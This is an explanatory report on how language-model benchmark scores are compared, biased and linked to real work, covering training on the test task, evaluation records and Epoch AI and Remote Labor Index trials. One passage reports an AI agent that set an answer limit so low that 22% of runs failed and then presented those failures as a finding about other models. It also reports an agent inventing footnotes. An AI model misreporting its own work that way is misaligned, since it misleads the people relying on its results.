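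Ranking models on single items avoids the logit problem, but errors in the answer key still affect the rankings. If the key is wrong, ONEBench ranks a model that answered correctly below every model that gave the key's wrong answer. This error remains even if more models are added. Correcting or removing the item fixes it but creates a new version of the benchmark that needs to be linked to the old one.

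### Contamination and preparation for a type of test

Training data can be contaminated with test material even if it contains no exact copies of test items. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) study semantic duplicates, which have the same meaning as a test item, and argue that contamination makes scores a biased estimate of how well a model does on unfamiliar material.

Developers can also prepare a model for a type of test without using any of the test's questions, for example by training it on many other multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task" and consider it acceptable or at least unavoidable (*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, 2025). It still distorts comparisons if some models have had more of it than others.

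They studied 56 base models, which had not yet been trained to act as chatbots. Models from after November 2023 did better than older ones trained with the same computing power. They then fine-tuned every model, or trained it further, on the same smaller dataset for each benchmark: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K.

To check the explanation, they also gave this training to some of the older models and compared them with older models that had not received it. They then trained both groups on the same data.

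| Lead in points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer over older, after equal fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prepared older models over unprepared ones | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups, after further equal fine-tuning | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The experiment reproduced the newer models' lead and then removed it, which is strong evidence that preparation caused most of the lead. Newer models had no lead on ARC and HellaSwag in their usual format, where a model's answer is the option text to which it assigns the highest probability. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options in the question, as MMLU does, a lead of similar size appeared. Memorised questions are a less likely cause, because memorised answers should have helped in both formats.

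A joint fit cannot separate preparation from ability. If a developer prepares a model for most popular benchmarks, the model's general score rises. If the developer prepares it for only a few, its higher scores on those benchmarks can look like a specialized ability.

#### Giving every model the same preparation

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, producing 1,464 models. The average tau between the rankings on two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and tau increased for 274 of the 276 pairs. For the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84. The first principal component's share of the variance grew from 70% to 86%, so some of the smaller factors in other studies may reflect differences in preparation instead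 of separate abilities.

Zhang and colleagues found that ranking base models by how well they predicted ordinary text before fine-tuning gave nearly the same order as ranking them after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78. The new rankings therefore reflect something the models already had, and fine-tuning does not simply make all models alike. But the models had at most 14 billion parameters, and almost all the benchmarks were multiple-choice, so the result may not apply to large models and long tasks.

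Another weakness is that scores depend on the choice of training data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026), a small mathematics model's score on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on which collection its 1,000 fine-tuning examples came from. The paper's alternative needs only one question with a known answer. It trains the model on that question, then on the rest of the benchmark without the answers, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. With this method, changing the first question changed scores by less than 1 point.

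Before Wang and Heckel trained the models on the test questions, reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points higher than that base model. Afterwards, most of the gap was gone, although a version trained on the answers of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage. Because training on the test questions could make the results suspect, they also trained on one half of the benchmark and tested on the other. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

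Equal preparation could also change what developers do. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats a leaderboard as a game between developers and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer gains by changing strategy alone. Under mild conditions, tuning all models before the test creates a single equilibrium, in which the leaderboard ranks models by their underlying quality.

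These methods require training access, which many companies don't offer for their best models. They also measure what a model could do after adaptation. A buyer who wants to use a model as it is has good reason to prefer the ordinary score, because that buyer benefits from the developer's thorough preparation.

### What more data can fix, and what shared records supply

More data fills sparse cells, and extra runs, items and models shared between benchmarks reduce random noise as long as their errors are independent. More data doesn't remove the bias from selective reporting and unequal preparation, because each new score can have the same bias. An interval calculated from the scatter of the scores then narrows around a wrong value. Differences between harnesses may average out if each model has results from many evaluators, but not if one developer always tests its own models under better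 conditions.

To correct such biases, analysts need to know where each score came from. The *Every Eval Ever* project provides a common format and a public database for this information. By 4 May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 aggregated results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Each record lists who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and what the metric means. It can also include the model's answer to each item, which ONEBench and EmbedLLM need. The database can hold both MMLU scores of LLaMA 65B and show where each came from.

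Recording what a metric means prevents some mistakes that no statistical method could repair. For example, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and software can calculate it per word or per token. On the same text, with the same total error, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. Someone who merged per-token and per-word scores would mistake this difference in units for a difference between models.

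Batzner and colleagues also reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three models and compared individual answers with the official records, which exposed causes of disagreement that total scores alone would not have revealed. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched. On another benchmark, they could not compare answers because a change in the order of the data had made the software select different examples. On a third, the Pythia model's official answers were empty and had scored zero, but in the new run the model produced text and earned some points.

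The records are still incomplete. Averaged equally across the 31 source formats, only 23% of results include the temperature and 27% the platform that ran the model. Across all individual results, the platform is missing or unknown for 98%. The database gives every run its own identifier and leaves analysts to find duplicates. A label distinguishes tests by a model's developer from independent ones, so researchers can fit the two groups separately and look for a systematic gap, but they can't recover results that a developer never published.

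## How far a general score predicts real work

Even if every score were comparable, a general score would only summarise how models do on benchmarks, while employers and policymakers mostly want to know how well models do actual work. In psychological testing, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure, and predictive validity is how well its scores forecast a separately measured result. For example, a university entrance exam has predictive validity if applicants with higher scores later get better grades.

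Researchers have mostly checked the methods in the earlier sections by predicting hidden benchmark scores. This is a weak test of how well a general score predicts real work, because the hidden benchmarks resemble the known ones. Anson Ho argues in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) that benchmark makers need to run tests quickly and automatically, which limits them to clean tasks with a clear end point. A model that is good at such tasks, or well prepared for them, will do well on both known and hidden benchmarks, even if it fails when a client's instructions are vague. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that models did much worse on "messier", less structured tasks, but found little evidence that progress was slower on more realistic ones.

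High benchmark scores may not lead to large economic effects, even when the benchmark carefully imitates paid work. OpenAI built GDPval from realistic tasks in many occupations, with the help of hundreds of experts. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after the benchmark was released, but Ho notes that AI's economic effects remained muted.

### Do economic benchmarks measure something of their own?

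Leaderboards now list economic benchmarks like GDPval next to exam-style tests. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) asked whether the economic benchmarks measure anything that a general score misses. Zhu used the Artificial Analysis leaderboard of 6 July 2026, for which all models were run with the same harness, and treated each reasoning setting of a model as a separate configuration. The main tests use only the 96 of 548 configurations that had results on all twelve benchmarks.

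Four of the twelve benchmarks are economic: GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. In the last two, a model uses tools to serve simulated customers. The other eight cover scientific knowledge, physics, coding, long documents and instruction following. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the data.

#### The structural test

The structural test uses factor analysis to check whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. On the original scores, one component explained 79% of the variance, and parallel analysis kept only one factor. But newer models tend to be better at everything, so Zhu also removed the trend over time. For each benchmark, the study fitted

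standardised score = constant + slope × release date + residual,

and repeated the factor analysis on the residuals. The part this removes includes real progress, so the adjusted analysis shows what the benchmarks have in common beyond a shared rise over time.

When Zhu extracted three factors, adjusting for release date lowered the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. This fall of 14.9 percentage points just missed the threshold of 15, and its 95% interval runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. With one configuration per model, the fall was 24 points. Release date therefore probably accounts for part of the general factor, but how much is very uncertain.

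Parallel analysis again supported only one factor after the adjustment, so the economic benchmarks failed the structural test. In the three-factor version, which parallel analysis did not support, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same factor, but so did AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that penalises made-up answers. AA-Omniscience loaded more strongly (0.69) than τ³-Banking (0.54) and τ²-Bench (0.50), so this factor is hard to interpret as an ability specific to paid work.

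#### The predictive test

For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. Zhu fitted each prediction formula on four fifths of the configurations and tested it on the remaining fifth. The table shows averages over the four economic benchmarks.

| Information used for the prediction | Typical error, in standard deviations | R² |
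|---|---|---|
| Release date and model size | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Average score on the other eleven benchmarks | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Three factors from the other eleven benchmarks | 0.43 | 0.81 |

A plain average predicts most of the differences between models. Using three factors removes about 16% of the remaining squared error. This improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the reduction in squared error runs from 0.019 to 0.055.

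The three factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight non-economic benchmarks, where the average gain was slightly larger. Some of the improvement may come simply from giving more weight to the benchmarks most similar to the hidden one, which a plain average cannot do. With two prediction methods based on decision trees, however, the three factors did worse than the plain average, although both methods were less accurate than linear regression.

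The main limitation is that the other economic benchmarks stayed among the predictors. When Zhu hid GDPval, for example, the formula could still use Terminal-Bench and τ³-Banking. The test therefore doesn't show how well exam-style scores alone predict work-like ones. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would have been a sharper test.

#### Why the tests disagree

The economic benchmarks failed the structural test, yet several factors predicted them better than one average did. A pattern can be too weak to count as a factor under that test and still make predictions slightly more accurate. On the original scores, the second component had an eigenvalue of 0.91, or 7.6% of the variance across twelve benchmarks. To pass parallel analysis, it would have needed 1.57, or 13%, because random tables of this size sometimes reach that level.

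Zhu concludes that benchmark makers should run both tests and state which one supports a claim of validity. Both tests use only leaderboard scores, so even a benchmark that passed both might not predict how well a model does a job.

### Epoch AI's trials on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on tasks its employees do. In February 2026, Ho asked AI agents to rebuild the web interface of an economic model, write a newsletter article and publish a finished article online. They failed at all three. Publishing the article is mostly routine and takes Ho about two hours, but one agent struggled to copy text between two websites and another invented the footnotes.

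Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a later, larger trial in the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief*. It had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of the six models received a workspace, a Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would. They had one attempt per task and no human help.

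In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report how AI models scored when Epoch AI graded their results with the criteria it applies to its employees' work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart.

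#### Why 65% of the criteria can mean no finished work

A result that meets most criteria can still be unusable. Suppose a task has ten criteria, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability.

| Average share of criteria met | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising a score from 65% to 80% barely changes how often the work is acceptable, while raising it from 90% to 99% changes it a great deal. A model can therefore improve steadily for a long time without completing any tasks, then start completing many. Real criteria are not independent or equally hard, and Hong and colleagues suspect that models meet the easier ones first. If so, a score of 65% overstates how close they are to doing the job.

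Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Epoch AI removed that task from the trial and now partly automates it in its daily work. Because the trial leaves out tasks that models can already do, it cannot measure what share of Epoch AI's work they could take over.

#### What so few tasks can show

Eleven tasks are enough to show that the models were not reliable replacements for these employees, but not enough to estimate a success rate. If a model has a true success rate p on similar tasks, the chance that it fails all 11 is

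(1 − p)¹¹,

which is still 5% when p is 24%. A model that could complete almost a quarter of such tasks might therefore fail every one in a single trial. The tasks also come from one research organisation with its own standards, and other employers might accept work that Epoch AI would reject.

The trial is also too small to rank close competitors. On 23 October, GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Fable 5.1 scored 166. Astra's lead is almost certain under the Bayesian fit, but the two models were roughly tied in the trial. This could be due to chance or to their different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives earlier index values of 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

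*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on a trial of those two models and four others. None of the six met the standard for employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest general scores on Epoch AI's index.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index is a larger test of real work, which the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, developed with Scale Labs. It consists of 240 projects that professional freelancers had already completed, in areas such as architecture, 3D design, video, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare a model's work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the model's work to be at least as good.

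GPT-5.2 matched experts on GDPval, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports an automation rate of only 2.5% for it. GDPval and the benchmark in that paper cover different work and judge it differently, so matching professionals on one doesn't imply matching them on the other.

Newer models do far better. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a rate of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The next table lists these rates and two earlier ones alongside the models' scores on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's switch to the Bayesian fit in November barely affects the comparison.

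| Model | Epoch index, with date in 2026 | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 (1 September) | 1.25% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 (1 September) | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 (23 October) | about 21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 (11 November) | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 (11 November) | 41.3% |

The two models with equal index scores have about the same automation rate, and Fable 5.2 leads on both measures. With 240 projects, the standard error of each of the three newest rates is about 3 points, so chance cannot explain a 20-point lead. The doubling of the automation rate over 5 index points is unsurprising, because it is a rise of 0.97 logits, or 0.19 per index point, which is close to ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21.

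#### Why these cases do not establish a curve

Fitting Epoch AI's S-shaped curve to the table is not a reliable way to predict future automation rates. A curve through the three newest models gives a rate of 1.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, which is almost exactly right, but 7% for Fable 5, which is less than half the actual rate.

A curve through Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 is flatter, and reaches an automation rate of 90% at an index score of about 196, compared with about 187 for the steeper curve. If the index keeps rising by 14 points a year, the two curves would reach 90% about eight months apart. Five models at four positions on the index are too few to tell which curve is better, or whether the relationship follows such a curve at all.

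The Center for AI Safety also changed the test conditions for its newer results. It gave models stronger scaffolds, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it was good enough or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two models in that round. Gemini 3 Pro was tested before these changes, so the better set-up may explain part of the rise from 1.25% to 15.8%.

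Converting the index into time horizons doesn't solve the problem either. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates do not fall as projects take people longer. The models tested could not transcribe music, which can be quick for a professional, but they took only minutes to do some digital art and coding that takes a person hours.

### Correct order or missing abilities

General scores may put models in roughly the right order but reveal little about their absolute competence. The table supports this, since a model with a higher index score never has a lower automation rate than one with a lower score. All-or-nothing grading can explain why models with record scores still fail most projects, without assuming that they lack some separate ability. But the five models were released over about a year, so the order could reflect both measures rising over time. Comparing models released in the same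 season would be a stricter test, but Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are only one such pair.

Another interpretation is that work tests measure abilities that most benchmarks miss. The failures in Epoch AI's trials suggest these may include judging one's own results and noticing that a chart is hard to read. Using graphical software may be another, since Ho cites a finding that time horizons for visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures. Zhu's structural test is weak evidence against the existence of such abilities, because the leaderboard's only benchmark with images had too few results to be among the main twelve.

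The strict grading probably explains much of the gap between high index scores and low automation rates, but the kinds of mistakes models make suggest that they also lack some abilities. To separate these explanations, researchers could use each model's general score to predict its results on two work tests, then compare the prediction errors. If models that did better than predicted on Epoch AI's tasks also tended to do so on the Remote Labor Index, the two tests would probably share an ability that the general score doesn't measure. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 between the prediction errors would take about 30 models, far more than have results on both tests.

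Collecting that many results would be expensive because people have to grade the work. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge that it had calibrated on four earlier models. The judge ranked models well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human results, but the automation rates it gave were too high. It gave GPT-5.5 17.9% when human graders gave 6.25%, and Claude Opus 4.8 18.8% when they gave 8.33%. One reason for the error is that checking a 3D design properly means opening it in professional software, which the judge has as much trouble using as the models it grades do.
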